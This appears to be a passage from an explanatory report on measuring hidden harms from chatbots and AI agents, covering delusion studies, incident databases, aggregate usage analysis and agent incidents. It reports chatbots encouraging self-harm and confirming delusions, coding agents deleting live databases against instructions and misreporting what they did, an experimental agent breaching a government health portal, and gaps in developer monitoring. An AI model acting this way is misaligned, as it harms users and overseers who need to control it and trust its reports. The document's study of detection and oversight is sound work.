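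Two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of 133 violent ones, so a company that relied on the software alone would have had many false alarms. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56.4 per cent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. After violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 16.7 per cent of cases and encouraged it in a third. (One passage of the paper gives 17 per cent for encouragement, apparently by mistake.)

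These percentages describe how chatbots behaved with 19 people in serious trouble, not how often a typical user gets such replies. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so every participant was bound to show some, and they had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, but for the same reasons, one in 19 is not a meaningful death rate.

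The data also leave the direction of some effects unclear. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or the people most attached to it may have talked longest anyway. Still, the logs show far more about how these conversations develop than press stories could, and other researchers can apply the same definitions to a more representative sample.

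### Searches of medical records

Psychiatric records can include people who never contacted a journalist or lawyer. Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients in central Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" (Aarhus University, *New research*). The search, which included misspellings such as "ChatGBT", found 181 notes about 126 patients, according to PsyPost. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients, most often by worsening their delusions (11 patients).

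The study has two possible denominators, and neither gives the true rate. Thirty-eight of 54,000 patients is 0.07 per cent, but many of those patients may never have used a chatbot, and others may not have mentioned it. Thirty-eight of the 126 patients with a relevant note is 30 per cent, but a doctor is more likely to write down that a patient uses ChatGPT if it seems to be causing trouble. The share of chatbot-using patients who came to harm probably lies somewhere between the two, which is a very wide range. (The match between 0.07 per cent and OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania is a coincidence.)

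Østergaard says the 38 cases are a small part of the total, since the search could find only what staff had written down. Notes about harmful chatbot use became more common over time, which he attributes partly to greater awareness among staff. Some patients also used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. The researchers stress that the study does not prove a causal link.

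How researchers define a case also affects the count. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a search of notes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, included only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. It therefore leaves out people whose chatbot worsened only an eating disorder, which the Danish group included. The Vanderbilt researchers also separated patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis from those who only had delusions about AI. A keyword search alone would mix the two groups, even though someone who believes an AI is controlling his thoughts may never have used ChatGPT.

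### Conversations exposed through share links

Thousands of private chats became public because users created links to share them. Online Journalism Awards describes how two Wall Street Journal reporters collected publicly indexed ChatGPT logs and found the chatbot reinforcing delusions about religious awakenings, otherworldly origins and scientific discoveries. The Washington Post analysed 47,000 shared conversations from June 2024 to August 2025 that the Internet Archive had preserved, according to Slashdot's *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data*.

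Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No* reports that the Post found about 17,500 replies that began with words such as "yes" or "correct", roughly ten times as many as began by disagreeing. This fits other evidence of sycophancy but doesn't measure it, because "yes" is often the right answer. Measuring it would require checking how many of the 17,500 users were wrong.

Academics have built larger collections. *ShareChat* (2025) assembled conversations from links that users had created voluntarily. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) uses this data and counted 129,584 conversations in one version, including 94,086 with ChatGPT and only 911 with Claude. It also uses WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations from people who had opted in, and warns that differences between the two sets partly reflect how researchers gathered them.

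People share a chat because it is useful, funny or important to them, so shared chats are not a random sample. Some delusions probably look more common in them than they are, because ChatGPT told users who believed they had made grand discoveries to tell the world, and a share link is an easy way to do that. Someone who has confided suicidal thoughts is much less likely to create a link, so shared chats probably understate how common such conversations are.

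### Incident databases

Several organisations keep public lists of AI failures. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, the AI Incident Database listed 1,460 incidents, while a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards". Both rely mainly on news articles. People submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors check them. The OECD's software groups articles about the same event only if they appear within four days of each other, so it can count a later article as a new incident.

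The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, and just 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. If some of those contributors lost interest, the count could fall even if AI systems became no safer. The number of articles attached to an incident does not reliably measure press interest, because one enthusiastic contributor may have submitted most of them (*From Incidents to Insights* (2025)).

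In February 2026 the OECD's monitor listed the Danish study itself as an incident. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry with AI-generated text, states that chatbot use directly led to worse mental health and even suicides, but Østergaard's group had said it had not documented a direct causal relationship. The monitor also counts the entry as one incident, although the study describes 38 patients.

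Mengesha and colleagues used the databases to check how often chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using figures that OpenAI had published for ChatGPT, the researchers estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The estimate is of conversations with a bad reply, not deaths, and it assumes that other chatbots behaved like ChatGPT.

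Chatbots may have become safer even as entries in the database rose sixfold. The researchers estimate that the number of conversations in which people sought such support tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, and that the share with a bad reply fell from about 60 to 33 per cent. They are only moderately confident in this result. If it is right, total harm grew while the average conversation became safer, and the database could not properly show either change.

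Press attention can distort trends in both directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that journalists report more incidents as AI attracts public interest, but may lose interest in individual failures once AI becomes routine. Attention also differs between companies. Allmendinger and colleagues found that OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's owner. That may partly reflect how many people use ChatGPT and how closely the English-language press follows it.

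Slow harms are the most likely to be missing from incident databases. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) explains that two of the main databases define an incident as a single event, and one specifies that it should be "sudden". *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, gives growing dependence on a chatbot as an example of a harm that rarely produces such an event. None of those incidents includes the child's own account, and all the information came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

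### What one case, twenty cases or none can show

A genuine transcript proves that a chatbot can give a certain kind of reply to a real user, but it doesn't show whether such replies are one in a hundred or one in a billion. The developer still has good reason to investigate, and if the reply could help kill someone, the developer should act before anyone knows the rate.

**Twenty similar cases** can establish a pattern if the people did not know each other and did not get the story from the news. Investigators can look for what the cases have in common, but they need to compare them with ordinary use. For example, GPT-4o featured in all of the first eight California lawsuits, but it was also ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, so this is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

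If 0.2 per cent of harmful private exchanges are reported, as assumed earlier, 20 reports would suggest a total of roughly 10,000. Because that percentage is very uncertain, the total could be anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000.

What an absence of known cases shows about frequency depends on how thoroughly somebody looked. If a developer reads 3,000 randomly chosen exchanges and finds no harm, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 are harmful. A chatbot with a million exchanges a day could still produce nearly 1,000 harmful ones daily. If the developer only waits for complaints, and each harmful exchange has a 0.2 per cent chance of being reported, it has a 5 per cent chance of hearing nothing even after 1,500 harmful exchanges. For public posts with 44 readers each, of whom one in 100 would report a harmful post, the chance of hearing nothing falls to 5 per cent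 after only seven harmful posts.

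## Estimating hidden harms from aggregate usage data

People who never complain, share a chat or go to court still leave conversations on the developer's servers. *Aggregate analysis* uses an AI model to judge each of many such conversations and reports only group-level results, so that no person reads the individual chats. A developer can use it to look for harms that nobody has reported and to estimate how common they are. However, when a harm is rare, the model's false alarms can far outnumber the real cases.

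### How Anthropic Insights works

Anthropic has described its system, Anthropic Insights, in detail. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, which was the system's original name, set out how it works:

1. The software takes a random sample of conversations, such as a million from about a week on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service.
2. A model reads each conversation and answers questions that analysts have written, such as what the user wanted or how concerning the exchange was on a scale of 1 to 5. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
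3. A second model turns each written answer into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters. Analysts decide how many clusters there will be.
5. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each cluster, along with some from just outside it, and writes a title and a short description.
6. The software drops clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
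7. A model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

Analysts see each cluster's description and size, but not the chats. The software drops small clusters because even a vague description might identify a group of two or three people. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from the system's results, gives 50 chats as an example of a minimum cluster size.

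Anthropic tested these protections on 5,000 conversations. About 10 per cent of the raw chats contained private information, compared with 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. An AI model also made these judgements, although it had been right 98 per cent of the time on separate test examples.

The system can find problems that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic ran it after Claude became able to operate a computer in October 2024, because staff could not anticipate everything that might go wrong. For safety work, the company omits the last two steps so that a few authorised employees can trace a worrying cluster to particular accounts. They found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, even though no single conversation broke the rules.

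In that case users were misbehaving, not Claude. To find misbehaviour by Claude, analysts have to examine its replies, which are harder to judge than the subject of a chat.

### What the accuracy figures cover

Tamkin and colleagues first tested the system on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94 per cent of them in the right one of 20 categories, compared with the 5 per cent expected from random guessing. On a second set, about worrying subjects such as making illegal drugs, the figure fell to 84 per cent. The researchers think Claude's tendency to avoid such subjects caused part of the drop, both when it wrote the test conversations and when it sorted them.

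They also checked real data by hand. Of 200 summaries, 96 per cent were accurate, and about 3 per cent of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there.

These results are mostly about topics, and a model can recognise a conversation about astrology without being able to tell whether Claude was too agreeable in it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that the 2024 paper did not validate questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, and warns against citing its accuracy figures for them. The 2024 researchers did compare Claude's and human reviewers' rankings of how concerning the 200 conversations were, and found a correlation of 0.84. But Claude and the reviewers could rank the conversations similarly and still disagree about how many were harmful.

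The appendix also describes several ways the system can exaggerate harm. If Claude has to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. The instructions for naming clusters slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps safety staff but makes the results sound worse. In the appendix's example, simple agreement with a user might be described as "uncritical sycophancy".

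Cluster sizes are also unreliable, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore recommends estimating prevalence by giving the model a fixed set of categories, with an option for "nothing notable" when a question might not apply. Analysts can then use clusters to see what kinds of conversation make up each category.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI has used fixed categories to estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress. The figures below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), except for the numbers of people, which assume 800 million weekly users.

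| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once. The figures are also weekly, and OpenAI did not publish an annual one. The share over a year would be 0.07 per cent if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, but about 3.6 per cent if a completely different group did so each week.

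All three estimates describe users and don't measure how many of them ChatGPT harmed. They count a suicidal person the same whether the chatbot persuades that person to call a friend or encourages them to die.

To estimate the number of harmful exchanges, outsiders would also need to know how often ChatGPT replied badly. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its standards by about 65 per cent in conversations about suicide and other mental-health emergencies, and by about 80 per cent in those showing emotional reliance. It did not publish the starting rates, so outsiders cannot work out what share of replies were still bad after the update. A 65 per cent reduction would leave 3.5 per cent of replies bad if the starting rate was 10 per cent, but 0.35 per cent if it was 1 per cent.

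OpenAI published scores from a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The updated model met the company's standards in 91 per cent of them, up from 77 per cent before the update. OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to go wrong, so 9 per cent is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Deciding what counts as a failure is also hard. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies on mental health agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

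OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly as it improved its methods, and that later figures might not be comparable with earlier ones. A lower figure next year could therefore mean that fewer users were in distress, or just that OpenAI had changed its classifier.

### False alarms when cases are rare

Three measures describe a classifier's mistakes. *Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of real cases that it finds. *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real, and it was very low in the earlier example of planned attacks.

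Suppose 0.07 per cent of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier has 99 per cent recall and 99 per cent specificity:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs | 693 | 7 | 700 |
| Users without signs | 9,993 | 989,307 | 999,300 |
| Total | 10,686 | 989,314 | 1,000,000 |

Only 693 of the 10,686 flags are correct, so precision is about 6.5 per cent. If the developer published the share of users flagged without correction, the figure would be 1.07 per cent, about 15 times the true share.

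A developer that knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.010686 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.000686 / 0.98, which gives the original 0.07 per cent.

The correction works well only if the developer knows the specificity very precisely. The same number of flags implies a prevalence of about 0.02 per cent if the specificity is 98.95 per cent, and about 0.12 per cent if it is 99.05 per cent. An uncertainty of 0.05 percentage points either way therefore makes the highest estimate about six times the lowest. To measure specificity that precisely, the developer would need to test the classifier on roughly 150,000 users whose cases are known to be harmless.

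Checking a random sample of the flags takes less work. In the example, about 65 out of 1,000 sampled flags would be correct. If the developer knew the recall, it could then estimate prevalence at between about 0.05 and 0.09 per cent. But a person or a more accurate model would have to review those users' chats, which reduces the privacy that aggregate analysis offers.

Recall is harder to measure because the missed cases are scattered among nearly a million unflagged users. Even if the classifier missed half of all real cases, a reviewer who checked 10,000 of those users would find only three or four. A developer may therefore know how many false alarms it has removed but not how many people it has overlooked.

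OpenAI says in its post that it accepts some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, and compares this to screening for a rare disease. It does not report its classifiers' precision or recall, or explain whether it corrected the published rates. The estimate of 0.07 per cent could therefore be much too high or much too low, and its two decimal places make it look more certain than it is.

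### Harms too rare for the sample

Even a perfect classifier can find only harms that occur in the conversations it examines. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n conversations is (1 − 1/100,000)^n. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, a developer must examine about 300,000 conversations.

This is a small number for a busy chatbot. In the earlier private example, with a million exchanges a day and the same rate of harm, the first user report took 50 days on average. A perfect classifier would probably find a case in less than a third of one day's traffic. Aggregate analysis could therefore detect a fault much sooner, provided the developer already knows how to recognise it.

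An analyst looking for an unknown fault depends on clustering, which needs many more cases. A sample of 250,000 conversations would contain 2.5 cases on average, with an 8 per cent chance of containing none. If two or three cases formed their own cluster, the software would drop it for being too small. More likely, they would end up in a larger cluster of similar but harmless chats, whose description would not mention them.

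If each cluster must contain at least 50 conversations, the developer would need a sample of five million to have 50 cases on average. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at about $49, so five million would have cost roughly $2,400 at 2024 prices. Getting all 50 cases into the same cluster would be harder than paying for the sample, because Claude may describe the same behaviour differently in different chats.

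The cases also have to come from enough different people. If Allan Brooks had split his 300 hours with ChatGPT into 50 conversations, they still would not have met a requirement for many accounts.

Analysts can have a model select relevant conversations before clustering them, as Anthropic did when it looked for problems around the 2024 American election. This is less effective when the target is very rare. If 50 of five million conversations are harmful, a model that is 99 per cent accurate on both harmful and harmless conversations will select nearly all 50, along with about 50,000 harmless ones. The harmful share rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000, but the analyst still has to separate the harmful conversations from the rest.

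Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their system is not useful for finding a single instance of extreme misuse. The same applies to a single disastrous reply. A complaint from the recipient or a relative may be a better way to find it than a study of a million ordinary chats.

### Judging Claude's replies

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues examined what Claude said as well as the user's condition. They used Clio to study 1.5 million consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model first removed conversations that had little relevance, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user had malicious intentions. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

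The researchers looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, which they call "reality distortion potential". They counted a conversation as severe if Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied invented information. This happened in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe ones.

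The word "potential" is there because a transcript seldom shows what a user went on to believe or do. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and some reported acting on it. In 0.018 per cent, users had taken actions that appeared to conflict with their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice has little reason to go back and tell it.

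Conversations in which users adopted false beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, so low ratings would be a poor way to find them. Low ratings would be more useful for finding conversations involving actions that conflicted with users' values, which received a much lower share of thumbs-up ratings.

The team checked Claude Opus 4.5's ratings against human ones, and more than 95 per cent were within one level. This is a fairly loose test. If 600 of the 1,140 conversations rated severe were really moderate, the true rate of severe cases would be less than half the published one, but all 600 ratings would still count as within one level. The screening model also missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the estimates too low. The published margins of error, such as 0.045 to 0.052 per cent for adopted false beliefs, cover only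 sampling error and not these two problems.

The average also depends on what people use Claude for. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk in one of the three categories, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. More programming conversations would lower the overall rate even if Claude treated people with relationship problems exactly as before.

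Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for only a limited time, so to see whether the problem was growing, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, which the company keeps for longer. The share with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise was too gradual for the releases to explain all of it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating their chats.

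The study appeared in January 2026, about seven months after the sharp increase, though Anthropic may have noticed the change earlier. A developer that runs such a study only occasionally can take as long to discover a trend as some families took to go to court over a death.

### Heavy users and the average

A low average can hide serious problems among a small number of people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, working with MIT, ran 25 classifiers on more than three million conversations without any person reading them. The classifiers looked for emotional cues, such as loneliness in the user or pet names from the chatbot. The researchers focused on spoken conversations and compared randomly chosen users with heavy users, defined as anyone who had been among the thousand most active on a particular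 day.

They then looked more closely at about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English. Most of these users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Among the top tenth of users for each classifier, the cues appeared regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

Suppose one user in 100 shows signs of dependence in half of their conversations, and nobody else shows any. If everyone is equally active, these signs appear in 0.5 per cent of all conversations. The percentage would be the same if every user showed them in one conversation out of 200. A platform-wide average does not distinguish between the two situations, although in the first a few people may need help urgently.

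OpenAI could tell them apart because it linked the classifiers' results to internal user identifiers, which it could do without storing the chats for the study. Among heavy users with at least 14 days of activity, emotional cues generally stayed level or became less common, but for a small group they became more common. This kind of tracking might reveal a delusion that grows over several weeks. *Who's in Charge?* could not follow people this way because privacy restrictions limited it to one conversation at a time.

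However, tracking cannot show whether ChatGPT caused the change. Someone may talk to a chatbot more emotionally because of a divorce, for example, rather than because of its replies. Emotional cues are also not necessarily signs of harm, since a lonely person may benefit from a friendly conversation.

The classifiers seemed to detect something real. Among about 400 people with both survey answers and classifier results, those who regarded ChatGPT as a friend tended to show more emotional cues in their chats. But the comparison included only people who chose to answer the survey.

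The month-long study of 981 people, mentioned earlier, was a randomised trial, which is a better way to test for effects. The researchers assigned participants to text or one of two voice personalities, and to personal, practical or open-ended conversations. At the end, participants were on average less lonely but socialised less. The trial had no group that avoided chatbots, so these changes might have happened anyway. The researchers had recruited 2,539 people, and those who did not complete the trial may have had different experiences.

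### Access for outside researchers

Outsiders usually see only the usage data that AI developers choose to publish. AI researchers complain about this in Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Anka Reuel, a computer science PhD candidate at Stanford, told Guo that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that brings together and analyses real conversations with AI. Researchers can compare companies' claims with a collection like this, but it is not a random sample of all the conversations on a company's servers.

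Reuel's criticism came before Anthropic announced a pilot programme that partly addresses it. In August 2026 the company published results from three outside groups that had used Anthropic Insights for their own research: a Stanford laboratory that studies language technology, an Oxford laboratory that studies how people process information, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic (2026) believes that no AI company had previously let outsiders conduct public, independent studies of its usage data.

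Each group wrote its own questions and received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code. Anthropic could object to the groups' reports only over user privacy, confidential information, research accuracy or the risk of helping people break its rules, so the groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

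The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in more than half of the conversations. In early results from Oxford, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. METR is studying how much time Claude Code saves programmers. None of the published findings is an estimate of how often Claude harms people.

The researchers had much more control over the questions than over the data. Anthropic chose the researchers, drew the samples, ran the software and checked every cluster before handing over the results. The researchers never saw a real Claude conversation, so they could not check whether a description was fair or a sample was random. Their control over the questions makes their conclusions more independent than Anthropic's own, but someone who distrusts the company's data still has no way to verify it.

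Poorly worded questions were another problem. Anthropic's own staff often revise a question many times over several weeks, but repeating the privacy review for each revision would have taken the partners too long. The partners instead tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations, because people use Claude differently. Anthropic removed one set of Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions.

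The pilot also excluded business customers on the Team and Enterprise plans and everyone using Claude through the *API*, the connection that lets other companies build it into their own products. Its results therefore don't cover companion apps or customer-service bots that run on Claude. For Claude Code, Anthropic included only consumers who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models.

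Anthropic altered or removed less than 5 per cent of the clusters in each study, not counting the withdrawn Oxford question. It shared most evidence of misuse but held back descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards. This was sensible, since other people could copy the methods, but it also removed some evidence of Claude's own failures. If Claude had taught people to evade its safeguards, as ChatGPT reportedly did with the Tumbler Ridge attacker, researchers might have learned only what those people were trying to do.

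To test whether the results exposed anyone, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit, with more available if needed. They could not identify any users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained wording specific to that software.

This did not reveal who was using the project, so Anthropic did not count it as a privacy violation, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies. That would protect privacy better but make uncommon harms harder to find. At the rate reported in *Who's in Charge?*, a sample of 250,000 conversations would include about 190 with a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. If the software divided these among several clusters, each cluster might have too few users to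 be shown to outside researchers.

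## AI agents working inside private accounts and companies

Aggregate analysis covers what people and chatbots write to each other. An AI agent can also cause harm by deleting a file or entering a server, for example, and it may tell the user only that the task is complete. The evidence is then in the customer's files and logs, which the developer usually cannot open.

When something goes wrong, the customer may not suspect the agent. If the agent works through an employee's account, a log may record its actions under that employee's name. Careless colleagues and software bugs also cause problems, and they are more familiar explanations. Even if the customer does blame the agent, the customer's contract may prevent the developer from reading the session, and under zero data retention the session isn't stored.

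But customers have good reasons to notice serious damage and complain about it. A business that loses its main database will probably know within hours and want the data back. The probability of reporting such blatant harm could be far higher than the 0.2 per cent assumed for private chats.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", when the agent was not supposed to change live systems.

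Lemkin noticed the loss himself and complained on X on July 18, in a post that The Stack reproduces. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X that the company had seen the post. He promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit's staff had worked over the weekend and begun separating customers' test databases from their live ones. They also improved the recovery tools and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

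The agent's statements about what had happened were unreliable. When Lemkin questioned it, it said that it had panicked and ignored his instructions. It also told him that Replit's rollback function could not restore the database, but he recovered the data anyway. When a customer asks an agent to explain its actions, the agent generates new text that may not match what it did. ChatGPT similarly misled Allan Brooks when it claimed to have reported his conversation.

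A similar accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, the agent deleted PocketOS's live database in about nine seconds, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The agent also erased the backups, which were on the same storage volume. Crane described 30 hours of disruption in a post on X on Saturday, April 25, so the deletion had probably happened by Friday.

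Railway, the company that hosted the database, seems to have reacted quickly once Crane went public. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), a less careful account that gets the weekday wrong, says Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the online discussion. Crane and Railway both later said the data was back.

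TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, because Railway let a single command erase a volume and its backups without confirmation. Railway could ask for confirmation before a deletion, but Anthropic could also change the model and Cursor could limit what the agent is allowed to do, so a customer in this position may complain to the wrong company.

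Faster detection could not have prevented either database deletion, because each one finished before anyone could react. Lemkin and PocketOS therefore depended on being able to recover the data.

The delays in these two cases are probably shorter than usual because both men complained to a large audience. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and Lemkin had founded a community for software businesses. A customer who only writes to the support desk may wait longer for an answer, and a company that has lost its clients' records may not want to tell the public at all.

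### Claude Code in spring 2026

Slightly worse code is less obvious than a missing database. In March and April 2026, three product changes made Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, less capable. Anthropic explained them on April 23 in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. As with Anthropic's 2025 faults, the problem was degraded quality, not misaligned intent.

| Change | Began | Ended | Days |
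|---|---|---|---|
| Claude reasoned less by default, so that users waited less | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| A bug repeatedly discarded Claude's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| An instruction made Claude's messages shorter | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

Anthropic made the March 4 change deliberately and told users about it inside the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people kept the new default. The 34 days therefore mostly reflect how long Anthropic took to accept that users disliked the trade-off, not how long it took to discover a hidden fault.

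The March 26 change contained a hidden fault. When a user came back to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear Claude's older reasoning once, but it kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, so it became forgetful and repeated itself.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so users did not all report the same problem. Neither staff use of Claude Code nor the company's evaluations initially reproduced the faults. Many employees were using a different version from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also hid the March 26 bug, and one hid it in most command-line sessions even when staff tested public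 versions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of that bug.

The April 16 instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic's engineers found that it reduced performance only when they removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. They restored the earlier prompt in the next release.

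Some customers blamed themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic's early replies implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely responsible. Muratcan Koylan, who works at the AI company Sully.ai, complained that people's reactions "make you start questioning the quality of your own work". Anthropic published its full explanation 50 days after the first change.

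Self-doubt of this kind is a particular problem with coding agents because their mistakes end up in the customer's own program. If the program fails weeks later, a manager may blame the programmer who approved the code. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, warned that inexperienced developers would miss the flaws and put them into working products.

### The Medicare portal

In the Australian Medicare case, OpenAI held the records of the session but still took weeks to find the misbehaviour. Its agent entered the statistics portal on June 18, 2026, American time, and the company discovered this on August 11, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI notified Services Australia on September 10. Albanese made the breach public on September 23, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports, 97 days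 after it happened.

The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI was training and testing, and it was not working for a customer. It lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published statistics. Since this was an exercise, probably nobody was waiting for the answer or had a reason to ask how the agent had obtained it.

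OpenAI found the access only because it went back through old runs after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and that by October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with the help of its own models. It had informed more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving misaligned agents. OpenAI had stored every session, but nobody had read this one or set software to flag it at the time.

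Services Australia could also have noticed the access, which happened on its own server, but it did not. At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI's Jason Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if the company had not emailed the agency.

Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. In the email it eventually sent, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys for getting into a system). But in its September 28 statement, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Either the email was wrong on at least this point, or OpenAI changed its assessment soon after sending it. The agency would probably have been better off with an incomplete account in August, since waiting a month had not produced a complete one.

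OpenAI's choice of the public tip-off mailbox also caused delays, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone there saw the email. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute all learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon as saying that staff had thought of it as "a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

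OpenAI has since begun monitoring models in real time during training, with an alarm that goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. Kwon said this had allowed the company to tell the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. The notice was probably also faster because the company had by then decided to notify people before it understood everything, and because it was under intense public pressure in Australia.

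The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing tests going back to November 2025. If it finds an incident from that month, the incident will have gone undetected for close to a year. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases involving Australian government sites.

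### When an agent acts in public

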